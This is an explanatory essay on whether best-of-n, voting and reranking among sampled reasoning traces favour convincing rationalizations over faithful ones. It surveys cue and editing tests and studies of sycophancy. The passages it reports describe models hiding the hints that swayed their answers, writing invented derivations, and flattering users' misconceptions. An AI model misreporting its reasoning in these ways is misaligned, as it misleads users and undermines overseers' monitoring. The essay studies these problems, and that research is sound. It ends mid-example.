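# Whether selecting among many sampled reasoning traces favours convincing rationalizations over actual reasons

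## Reasoning traces, the ways of selecting among them, and what makes one faithful

A large language model, a program that continues text, usually does better on hard questions when it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Because the steps are in ordinary language, people also read them as an account of how the model reached its answer. That account can be wrong, because a model can take its answer from a hint in the prompt and still write a tidy derivation of it. Such a trace is a rationalization, meaning that it justifies an answer the model reached in another way.

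Developers often run a model many times on the same question and use a selector to choose which result the user sees. The selector may be a vote, a check against a known answer, a confidence score, or a second model that grades solutions. Selection tends to raise accuracy, but its effect on the accompanying reasoning is much less clear. Most selectors that score a trace have access to its text but not to the computation behind it, so they could favour traces that read well over traces that report what actually produced the answer.

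### How a model produces a trace and an answer

A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) writes this process in two steps, in which the model M takes an input x and generates first a trace, c ~ M(· | x), and then an answer, y ~ M(· | x, c).

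The second expression contains x as well as c because the model still has the whole prompt as input when it generates the answer. The answer can therefore depend directly on the prompt, bypassing the written steps. Most of the trouble with reasoning traces comes from this shortcut.

Repeated runs differ because the draws are random. A setting called temperature controls how random they are. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a greater chance. One different token early in a trace can change the rest of the reasoning and the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered No 198 times. They then asked whether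 the salt flat lies south of the river, and it wrongly answered No 126 times. A user who saw only one run of the second question could not have known how divided the runs were.

### The selection procedures on one small question

Take this question: a ticket costs 40 pounds, its price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%, so what does it cost now? The right answer is 37.50. Suppose a model produces four traces, and a verifier, meaning a model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct, scores each between 0 and 1. (The traces and scores are invented.)

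| Trace | Text | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A quarter of 40 is 10, so the price rises to 50. A quarter of 50 is 12.50, so it falls to 37.50. | 37.50 | 0.6 |
| B | A quarter of 40 is 10, so the price rises to 50. The fall outweighs the rise, so the ticket ends at 37.50. | 37.50 | 0.5 |
| C | The two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction. Equal and opposite changes cancel, so the ticket is back at its original price. | 40 | 0.8 |
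| D | A quarter of 40 is 10, so the price falls to 30. | 30 | 0.2 |

**Best-of-n** returns the complete trace with the highest score, which here is C, with the wrong answer. The scores can come from an outcome verifier, which judges whole solutions, or from a reward model, which developers train to score responses according to human preferences. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that as n grows, a confident but incorrect response can mislead the verifier.

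**Majority vote**, also known as self-consistency, ignores the scores and picks the most common answer. Here that is 37.50, since two traces end there. But the vote doesn't determine which trace to show with the answer. It counts traces A and B equally, even though A's steps lead to 37.50 and B is a flawed solution with a right answer, since nothing in it gets from 50 to 37.50.

A **weighted vote** is a hybrid of scoring and voting that adds up the scores behind each answer. Here the totals are 1.1 for 37.50, 0.8 for 40 and 0.2 for 30, so 37.50 wins. If A and B had scored only 0.35 each, 40 would have won, even with the same number of traces behind each answer. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), scoring can select a right answer that few traces reach, but only if the scores are reliable, while voting is more robust but has a more fixed ceiling. Papers use the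 names of these methods differently, and *LATTS* (2025), for example, calls a weighted vote "best-of-N".

Montgomery and colleagues compared these procedures on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 32 samples per problem from a distilled DeepSeek model. A single sample was right 51.9% of the time, best-of-n 60.8%, majority vote 66.6% and weighted vote 68.8%. These figures measure only correctness. Before scoring, they removed the long reasoning that the model writes first and gave the verifier only the write-up that follows it. This matters for faithfulness because the verifier never read most of the reasoning.

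**Step-level beam search** applies the selector before the traces are complete, so it needs a process verifier, which scores single steps. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes a search that extends each partial trace with several candidate next steps, scores them, prunes, and repeats. On the ticket question, the model might start with the four opening sentences in the table. Suppose the verifier gives "the price rises to 50" 0.9 both times, C's opening 0.5 and D's 0.1. A search that keeps two partial traces drops C and D before they are finished, then generates and scores new continuations of the other two. If the verifier had scored C's opening higher, the search could have dropped A just as early. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-n as beam search with a single level, where the only pruning comes at the end.

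**Tree search** also works on partial solutions, but it can go back to earlier ones. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program repeatedly picks a branch to extend, favouring those that have scored well or have rarely been tried. It then uses the result to update the scores of the earlier steps. It could return to C's opening even if that opening scored poorly at first. Lookahead search is a simpler method, which *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) treats as largely representative of how such methods would work at answering time. To score a step, the program has the model write k further steps and uses the score at the end of those. Plain beam search is the case where k = 0. With k = 1, C's harmless-looking opening would lead to the sentence about changes cancelling, where a competent verifier would catch the error.

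### Faithful, valid and convincing

A selector that reads text can reward three qualities that people often confuse, though each can occur without the other two. A trace is *faithful* if it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. It is *valid* if its steps are logically sound, whether or not the model relied on them. It is *convincing* if a reader or selector finds it persuasive.

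Suppose the prompt with the ticket question also mentions that a professor believes the answer is 40, and one trace reads: "The professor's answer is 40 and I have not checked it, so 40." If the professor's opinion did produce the answer, this trace is faithful. It is not valid, since an opinion proves nothing about the price, and few readers would find it convincing. Now suppose the prompt contains a leaked answer key with 37.50 in it, the model copies the number, and the trace reads only "40·5/4·3/4 = 600/16". The arithmetic is valid but had no part in producing the answer, and it won't convince a reader who doesn't see where the fractions come from. Trace C is only convincing if the professor's opinion tipped the model towards 40. It reads smoothly, but its central claim is false and it doesn't mention the professor.

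An unfaithful trace is hard to detect when it is valid and convincing, because nothing in its text shows that it is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes an example from work on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with features that compute the addition. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation came after the answer, unlike a reasoning trace, but the mismatch is the same. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) produces such traces on purpose. The same model either solves a mathematics problem or is given the correct answer and told to justify it, so a genuine solution and a rationalization both reach the correct answer.

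Barez and colleagues include soundness in their definition of faithfulness. For a study of selection, it is better to treat the two separately, because verifiers are trained on correctness and could improve validity without affecting faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) provides some evidence for this separation, having found no consistently clear association between its overall measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct.

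Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a more exact definition. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, and ask for three things:

- *Sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low. Someone who reads the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- *Completeness*: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the trace is known, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer, so there is no shortcut around the trace.
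- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C. Changing the trace changes the answer.

None of these conditions guarantees the others. A rationalization can be sufficient, because anyone could predict the answer from it, but unnecessary, because the model would have given the same answer without it. A trace can be necessary but incomplete if the model uses its steps and a hint in the prompt also affects the answer. The two main tests of faithfulness correspond roughly to necessity and completeness.

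### The cue test

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version they arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked that letter for the new question, and their traces gave other reasons for the choice without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues.

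In the modern version, the experimenter runs a question without any cue, then again with a cue that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one. The experimenter keeps only the cases where the answer changes to that option. A judge, normally another language model, then reads each trace from the cued run and decides whether it acknowledges the cue. In the ticket example, a model that answers 37.50 on its own and 40 after reading the professor's opinion has switched to the cued option, and its trace passes only if it includes the professor's opinion as a reason.

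A trace that fails this test can still have influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that omitted the cue and replaced each one with three dots. If the trace had no effect, the answer should have stayed the same. In many settings it changed in more than 20% of cases, and for one small Llama model with one type of cue it changed in 60%. The professor's opinion may make the model more likely to write that equal changes cancel, and that sentence may then lead it to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava call such a trace incomplete and object to calling it unfaithful. This is partly a dispute about words, because a reader of the trace still does not learn that the professor's opinion mattered. But the results do rule out the stronger conclusion that every trace that fails the test was written to justify an answer the model had already reached.

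The test can also err in the other direction. A trace may mention the cue in a final check even though the cue had no influence, and a careless judge will count that as acknowledgement. The test also covers only the influence the experimenter planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that most of this literature plants one known cue and measures one predefined behaviour, whereas a model on an ordinary prompt may respond to things nobody thought to look for.

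### The editing test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 traces per problem from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, then edited the traces and asked for the answer again. One edit cut the trace off after each sentence in turn. Another inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so the answer clearly depended on the written steps in this case.

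Often the reasoning trace does not change the final answer. On algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the answer was settled before the reasoning began. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that similarly found that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots to test whether the extra text helps merely by giving the model more computation, but accuracy did not rise. Rewording the trace made little difference to performance either, so the benefit did not seem to come from a code hidden in the phrasing.

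If a model gives the same answer after a step is edited out of its trace, it may still have used that step the first time. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several redundant routes to the same result. A changed answer doesn't settle the question either, because an edited trace can be so unlike the model's normal text that the model behaves unreliably. Even a clean positive result shows only that the trace affected the answer, not that it includes everything that did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be unfaithful even when it is not post-hoc.

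Jia and colleagues found that two measures of faithfulness ranked the same two models in opposite orders. On the cue test, Qwen3-8B was far more faithful than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, acknowledging the cue in 89.4% of its influenced traces compared with 54.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B ranked higher on the second measure, which is how much the answer distribution shifts when the model cannot use the trace. The measures do not all track the same thing, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one may not transfer to another.

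Another version of the test edits the task. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) build arithmetic and logic problems from explicit steps, change a step, and use a program to compute the new right answer. This distinguishes a model that works through the problem from one that copies a leaked answer, even though both give the same answer to the original problem. If the ticket costs 60 pounds instead of 40, the first model should answer 56.25, while the second will still answer the leaked 37.50. The method needs tasks where a program can compute the new answer, which rules out most questions in ordinary language. A model that did the right calculation internally but wrote down a different one would also pass.

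### How often traces are unfaithful before any selection

The broadest recent figures from the cue test come from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest of them from around the start of 2026. The questions were 498 multiple-choice items and the cues pointed to wrong answers. Across the five types of cue that consist of text, 10,276 runs switched to the cue's answer, and 69.7% of those acknowledged the cue. The range between models was wide, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of it. The type of cue mattered as well:

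| Cue | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

These percentages cover only the runs that a cue had swayed. In about one in ten of all 29,880 runs with a text cue, a model switched its answer without acknowledging the cue.

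The exact acknowledgement rates are not very reliable, but there is better evidence that they differ a lot between models and between cues. A second classifier, which matched keywords first and passed unclear cases to three judge models, gave a rate of 82.6% on the same traces. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025 (and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Young attributes the higher figure to more explicit cues, possible changes to the model, and a broader criterion for acknowledgement.

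By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in the reasoning text of about 87.5% of the influenced runs but in the final write-up of only 28.6%. A selector that reads only the write-up, like the verifier of Montgomery and colleagues, would miss most of these mentions.

Arcuschin and colleagues measured unfaithfulness without planting biasing cues in the prompts. They put 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, like the one about the river and the salt flat, to fifteen models, ten times per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards Yes or No on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. In the traces shown for the river example, the model applies a different standard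 to each version of the question. It compares hemispheres in one and says in the other that "south of" means nothing across continents.

These rates look much lower than Young's, but they count pairs of questions rather than traces, and the threshold excludes any pair where the model goes wrong only occasionally. The rates could also be too high. For the typical model, the only visible inconsistency in about half of the flagged pairs was in the facts that the traces cited, and different wording may have brought up different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think the pattern is too systematic for wording to explain it, and in a median of 18% of flagged pairs the facts stayed the same while the argument changed.

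To judge the effect of selection, we also need to know how much faithfulness varies between traces for the *same* question, which neither study reports. Young ran every model at temperature zero, with one trace per question and cue. Zaman and Srivastava instead drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k cue-following traces acknowledges the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90% at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the cue was metadata or marked options, drawing more samples barely raised it. So a selector can choose between acknowledging and non-acknowledging traces in some pools, but other pools contain hardly any traces that are faithful by this test.

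## The case that selection favours rationalizations, and the case that it does not

When some of the traces for a question acknowledge a hint and others hide it, the selector determines which kind the user sees. Critics of selection expect it to pick the polished trace that hides the hint, while defenders expect it to do no harm to faithfulness and to help on hard problems. Both arguments need some adapting, because few people on either side were writing about selection itself. The criticism comes mostly from work on training models with human feedback, and the defence from arguments about whether traces are worth reading. Much of the early evidence comes from outdated models from 2022 and 2023, and later experiments have changed some of the conclusions.

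### The argument that selection favours rationalizations

1. A selector that scores traces has only text as its input, so it cannot compare a trace with the computation behind the answer.
2. Of two traces that reach the same answer, one that admits to a hint, a guess or a bias tends to score lower than one that argues cleanly for the answer.
3. The more traces a model samples, the likelier it is that at least one of them is clean, even if most are candid.
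4. Best-of-n returns the trace with the highest score.

So when a hint, a guess or a bias produced the answer, best-of-n selection makes the user more likely to get a trace that hides that fact.

Suppose the professor's opinion sways the model to answer 40 on the ticket question in all sixteen runs. Fifteen traces include the professor's opinion, and one contains only the argument that equal and opposite changes cancel. A user shown one trace at random would have a fifteen-in-sixteen chance of learning about the professor. With best-of-16 and a selector that marks down appeals to authority, the user would see only the trace that leaves the professor out.

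The premise about access to the computation follows from how developers build these selectors. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common type of reward model as a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers often train it on pairs of responses to widen the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's. If two runs produce identical text, one by doing the arithmetic and the other by copying a leaked answer, both get the same score. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, point out that a human judge who has only the text can't tell such runs apart either. Human readers do badly even at working out which parts of a trace influenced which, according to research that *State over Tokens* (2025) cites.

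A defender can correctly object that text often contains evidence about the computation, such as an acknowledgement of the professor, and a developer could build a selector that rewards this evidence. But most selectors have another purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual gap between two objectives: people want explanations that reflect how the model reached its conclusion, while the evaluator typically has only the final answer and the surface form of the trace.

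### Whether candour costs score

The critics' argument depends most heavily on the claim that candid traces score lower. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback rewards explanations that convince people, even when they don't reflect the model's real reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, cite this suggestion and add a mechanism. Suppose the prompt contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the trace reports that it changed the answer. The reward model has no record of what the model would have answered without the cue, so it cannot verify the report and may score it as if the model had made it up. People may also prefer a simple response to one full of backtracking and apparent confusion. When Chua and Evans used a language model as the scorer, candid traces tended to score lower. Ferreira and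 colleagues found a similar penalty when the prompt had forbidden the use of the cue.

Chua and Evans also cite a 2024 prediction by Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski that optimization pressure to "look nice" will cause models to produce unfaithful traces. Best-of-n exerts this pressure more mildly than training does, because it can only pick out unfaithful traces that the model already produces, while training changes what the model writes. That difference disappears if developers then train the model on the traces that best-of-n picks.

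The best early experiment on best-of-n concerns a neighbouring problem, sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began with the human judgments that Anthropic used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and fitted a model of which response people chose:

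P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on how the two responses compare on feature i, αᵢ is that feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, since no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

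They then sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of n, for n up to 32. For comparison, they ran the same reward model with a preface in which the user asks for truthful responses. The reward model consistently picked more sycophantic responses without the preface than with it. But even without the preface, selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured: letting the user's opinion sway the answer, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

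A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then prompted the model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses per misconception and used the reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic. A selector that always preferred truthful responses would have chosen a sycophantic one in about 25% of cases, when the pool contained no truthful response. So in roughly half of these cases, the reward model selected a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

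The reward model often favoured a convincing falsehood, but selecting with it generally left less sycophancy than not selecting at all, so each side can find some support in the results. Critics can reply that the candidates differed in what they told the user, so the reward model's partial preference for truth worked against its preference for agreement. Among traces that all end in the same wrong answer, a preference for true answers cannot affect the choice, and only the preference for good presentation remains. That preference seems worth measuring separately, which Sharma and colleagues did not do. Their results concern truthfulness, which is different from whether a response gives its actual reasons. A response can agree with a user while openly saying that the user's opinion was the reason.

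### Whether more samples help the clean trace

If one run in ten produces a clean trace, the chance that 16 independent runs produce at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Sharma and colleagues relied on this effect to make the false responses in their misconceptions test persuasive. They sampled 4,096 of them and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

However, sampling more traces can also raise the chance that at least one is candid. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the growing chance of an acknowledgement under the professor cue as a sign that the opinion shapes the reasoning in every run, but the model only sometimes writes it down. They also consider that the model may be faithful only occasionally, and that their measure picks out the runs in which it is. They argue against this second interpretation because random faithfulness should produce similar growth for all cues,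 whereas the chance stayed almost flat for metadata and marked options.

That reply is not decisive, because the chance of at least one success cannot fall as samples accumulate, and the curve would also be nearly flat if candid runs were very rare for those cues. The dispute matters less for selection, since extra samples widen the range of traces in both directions and the scoring rule determines which end of that range the user gets.

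### The argument that selection does not favour them

1. Selection edits nothing. The model wrote every candidate trace before its answer, and before any selector scored it.
2. A selector that checks only the answer gives the same score to a trace that admits a hint and a trace that hides it, if the answers match.
3. On hard problems, a model needs intermediate results that it has written down to reach the right answer.
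4. A right answer to a hard problem therefore usually comes from a trace whose steps the model used.

So selecting for right answers does not favour traces that conceal their actual reasons over others that reach the same answer. On hard problems, it favours traces whose reasoning helped produce the answer.

Reasoning written before an answer did not necessarily produce that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received the answer 4 as a hint and wrote a multi-step derivation ending there, with invented arithmetic such as a jump from a cosine of 0.8 to 4/5 and from there to 4. The derivation came before the answer on the page, but the hint had fixed where it would end. Selection can also change the user's overall impression without altering any trace, as the sixteen runs on the ticket question show. Defenders can accept both points and still deny that selection *makes* a trace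 unfaithful, because a trace that reported what happened in its own run still does so after a selector has picked it.

Chua and Evans state explicitly that a rule that checks only the final answer rewards both kinds of trace equally. They think such a rule might even encourage candour during training, because a model that writes down the professor's opinion can weigh it against other evidence and so answer correctly more often. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that rewarding a right answer does not reward the model for making that answer depend on the trace, so it can learn to justify answers it already has. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly warns that outcome rewards cannot distinguish a genuine derivation from a simulated one. Defenders can reply that a rule that cannot tell the two apart favours neither.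 That is true among traces with the same answer, but it can fail when the answers differ, because a shortcut that often leads to the right answer will often pass the check.

Chua and Evans found that models trained on answer checks acknowledged planted cues far more often than ordinary models did, but later work suggests that this advantage may not extend to biases that nobody planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such biases in two models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers and the other by imitating examples. Both favoured applicants from racial or ethnic minorities. The first model also favoured women, and the second favoured applications in a formal tone. The paper concludes that reasoning models may be no more faithful than standard ones about natural biases like these.

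### Whether hard problems force the reasoning into the trace

The fullest defence of this premise is a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. A model produces each token in a single pass through its layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take. To carry a calculation further, it has to write something down and use that text as input to the next pass. A row of identical dots carries no intermediate result from one pass to the next, although with special training a model can use the extra positions to do more calculations side by side. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written tokens, which are mostly in readable, plain language.

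nostalgebraist does not claim that traces are always faithful. The essay expects unfaithfulness wherever training pushes against revealing the model's actual reasoning, and it allows that a trace could carry a hidden message beneath its apparent argument. This concession matters for selection. A reward model that marks down candid traces applies much the same pressure, only after the writing instead of during training. The essay therefore supports selection by answer checks much better than selection by reward models.

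The obvious counter-evidence comes from the editing test, in which Lanham and colleagues found that cutting a trace short often left the answer unchanged, and that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. A commenter on the post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* infers that some of the text doesn't affect the answer, and may be there only because the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

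nostalgebraist answers with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You get your voice back just in time to supply the last word. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but the editing test counts you as unfaithful because your answer doesn't follow from "your" explanation. Larger models find more questions as easy as this one, so they will more often ignore a corrupted trace. Lanham and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for the effect of size.

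This is a good reply, but it limits the defence to problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. On an easy question, the model may have worked out the answer before it writes the trace. The trace might still be accurate, but the need to write things down no longer guarantees that it is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai cot reasoning is often unfaithful* similarly argues that a model can exploit an easy hint within a single pass, but has to reason in the trace when a problem has many dependent steps. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave this more hopeful view some experimental support in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The paper suggests that traces may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, which doesn't require traces to report every influence on an answer.

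The essay made one mistake that later work helps to clear up. It described the experiment of Turpin and colleagues as if the traces had stayed roughly constant while the answers changed, and nostalgebraist later added a note withdrawing that account. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a cue's effect passes through the trace. Write x for the original prompt and c for its trace, xₕ for the prompt with the cue and cₕ for the trace it produces, and pₕ for the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. They compared two averages:

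- Direct effect: E[pₕ(xₕ, c) − pₕ(x, c)]. Add the cue to the prompt but keep the old trace.
- Indirect effect: E[pₕ(x, cₕ) − pₕ(x, c)]. Keep the old prompt but swap in the trace that the model wrote under the cue.

The traces analysed never mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. When the cue was an answer in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with the model taking the answer first and justifying it afterwards.

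These results support the claim that written steps affect the model's answer. But even if selection favours traces that the model used, it may not favour traces that tell the user about the professor.

### What reranking did to reasoning errors

Defenders of selection can also cite an experiment in which it visibly improved the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on written solutions to grade-school problems and sampled 96 solutions per problem. One selector took a majority vote on the answer and showed a random solution that reached the winning answer. The others weighted the votes by a verifier's scores and showed the highest-scoring solution for the winning answer, a procedure known as reranking. For each method, human raters then checked 200 solutions with correct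 answers for wrong steps.

| Training | Selector | Right answers with a wrong step | Range between raters | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Outcome verifier | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning | Process verifier | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Outcome verifier | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |

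Replacing the majority vote with an outcome verifier, while keeping the same fine-tuned model, cut the rate of flawed solutions from 11.4% to 4.4%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.4%, a difference of about two solutions in 200. The paper's headline improvement, from 14.0% to 3.4%, starts from a different and much larger model, Google's PaLM, so it does not measure the effect of reranking.

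The ranges are wide because raters often disagreed. The lower figure includes an error only if both raters marked it, and the upper figure includes it if either did. Errors fell with the verifier on both measures, from 4.8% to 0.6% on the lower and from 18.0% to 8.3% on the upper.

The outcome verifier learned only from whether final answers were right, yet its judgments of individual steps agreed with human labels 85% of the time. The answer-based labels it had trained on agreed with the human labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. If so, a selector can come to reward sound reasoning even when it is trained only on final answers.

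Uesato and colleagues also warn against generalizing. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a selector that looks for right answers will usually favour sound steps too. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users. The raters also measured the validity of the written reasoning, which, as Uesato and colleagues note, need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

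### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the reason for a selected answer. Defenders ask whether the trace reports what happened in the run that produced it. Critics ask why the whole system showed the user that answer. If a model answers 40 in seven runs and 37.50 in nine, and a verifier picks one of the seven because its trace reads smoothly, that trace about cancelling percentages may describe its own run quite accurately but still omit why the user sees 40 and not 37.50.

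The sides also make opposite guesses about whether scores rise or fall with faithfulness, and their most general premises don't settle this. A selector with no access to the computation could still favour faithful traces if faithfulness correlates with features it rewards, and a selector that edits nothing could still favour rationalizations if candour correlates with features it penalizes. The answer can differ between selectors. When Pan and Pan selected traces with right answers on arithmetic tasks, measured faithfulness was higher among the selected traces in all four model deployments they tested, whereas the reward-model results of Chua and Evans suggest the opposite.

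Finally, defenders need validity to be evidence of faithfulness, or the reranking results do not help them. It is evidence only if a model is more likely to write valid steps when it is using them than when it is justifying an answer it already has:

P(valid | steps used) > P(valid | rationalization)

Barez and colleagues cite examples in which a model makes an error in its trace and silently corrects it later. Such a trace is invalid and also misreports the computation, so a verifier that rejects it removes an unfaithful trace. Uesato and colleagues, however, give an example in which validity and faithfulness may differ. A man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplies 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but explains the last step by saying that "there are 2 days in a day". A rater has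 to mark that sentence as wrong. Yet the multiplications may well be how the model got to 12, so a verifier that replaced this solution with a better-worded one would improve validity without necessarily making the reasoning more faithful.

The inequality probably also depends on how capable the model is. A weak model that has seen a leaked answer will often make a mistake in the derivation, as with the cosine that turned into a 4, and a verifier can catch it. A strong model can write a correct derivation for an answer it copied, and the better it gets at this, the less we can infer from a valid trace about where the answer came from.

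## Whether the selector is itself part of the reason for the answer

The model finishes writing a trace before the selector runs, so even a trace that is faithful to its own run cannot include what the selector did. A third position therefore counts the selector as part of the reason for the answer, without claiming that it makes any trace unfaithful. How much of the reason a trace leaves out depends on how the system pairs traces with answers.

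### Three ways to pair a trace with an answer

Best-of-n returns the selected trace with the answer from the same run. If the trace is faithful, it therefore omits only the selector's part in why that answer was returned.

Other systems fix the answer by a vote and use a separate score to choose which trace to show with it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, propose a procedure of this kind called SC-Align. After a majority vote, a program takes the traces that support the winning answer and shows the one with the highest "Alignment Score" as the final explanation. The score measures resemblance to a reference trace that people have checked. For each pair of steps in a trace, a language model estimates the probability that one step entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The uncertainty of that estimate is

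H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where the sum runs over the three possible relations. The program turns the values for all pairs into a distribution, does the same for the reference trace, and computes 100 × (1 − D), where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. A trace therefore scores well if its steps relate to one another as the reference's steps do. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the model reached its answer.

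On 1,024 multiple-choice science questions and eight models, SC-Align raised the Alignment Score by an average of 7.66 points over an ordinary majority vote, and accuracy by 0.38 percentage points. The accuracy gain had to be small because the choice of trace can change the answer only when the vote is tied. In one comparison, a judge model rated SC-Align's trace more readable in 45.5% of cases and the ordinary vote's trace more readable in 22.5%. Wang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so the experiment shows only that a system can make its displayed reasoning read better while barely changing its answers.

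The link between the selector and the answer is weakest when the answer is fixed before the system samples explanations. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) describes an early pipeline of this type. GPT-3 writes several explanations, and a second model, trained on people's yes-or-no judgments of whether explanations are acceptable, filters them. GPT-3 writes the explanations too late to affect the answer, so they are not reasoning traces. One of them might still describe the earlier computation correctly, but the filter selects for what people accept.

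When the selected trace plays a smaller part in determining the answer, so does the selector. A best-of-n score determines both the answer and the trace the user gets, so it is part of the reason for the answer. In SC-Align, the vote is part of that reason, but the Alignment Score only determines which explanation the user gets.

### Sixteen traces and one hint

In an invented example, a model answers a question sixteen times, with a hint in the prompt that points to the wrong option, B. Ten runs answer B and six give the correct answer, A. All ten B runs would have answered A without the hint, but only four of their traces acknowledge it. The system shows the user one of the six B traces that don't acknowledge the hint.

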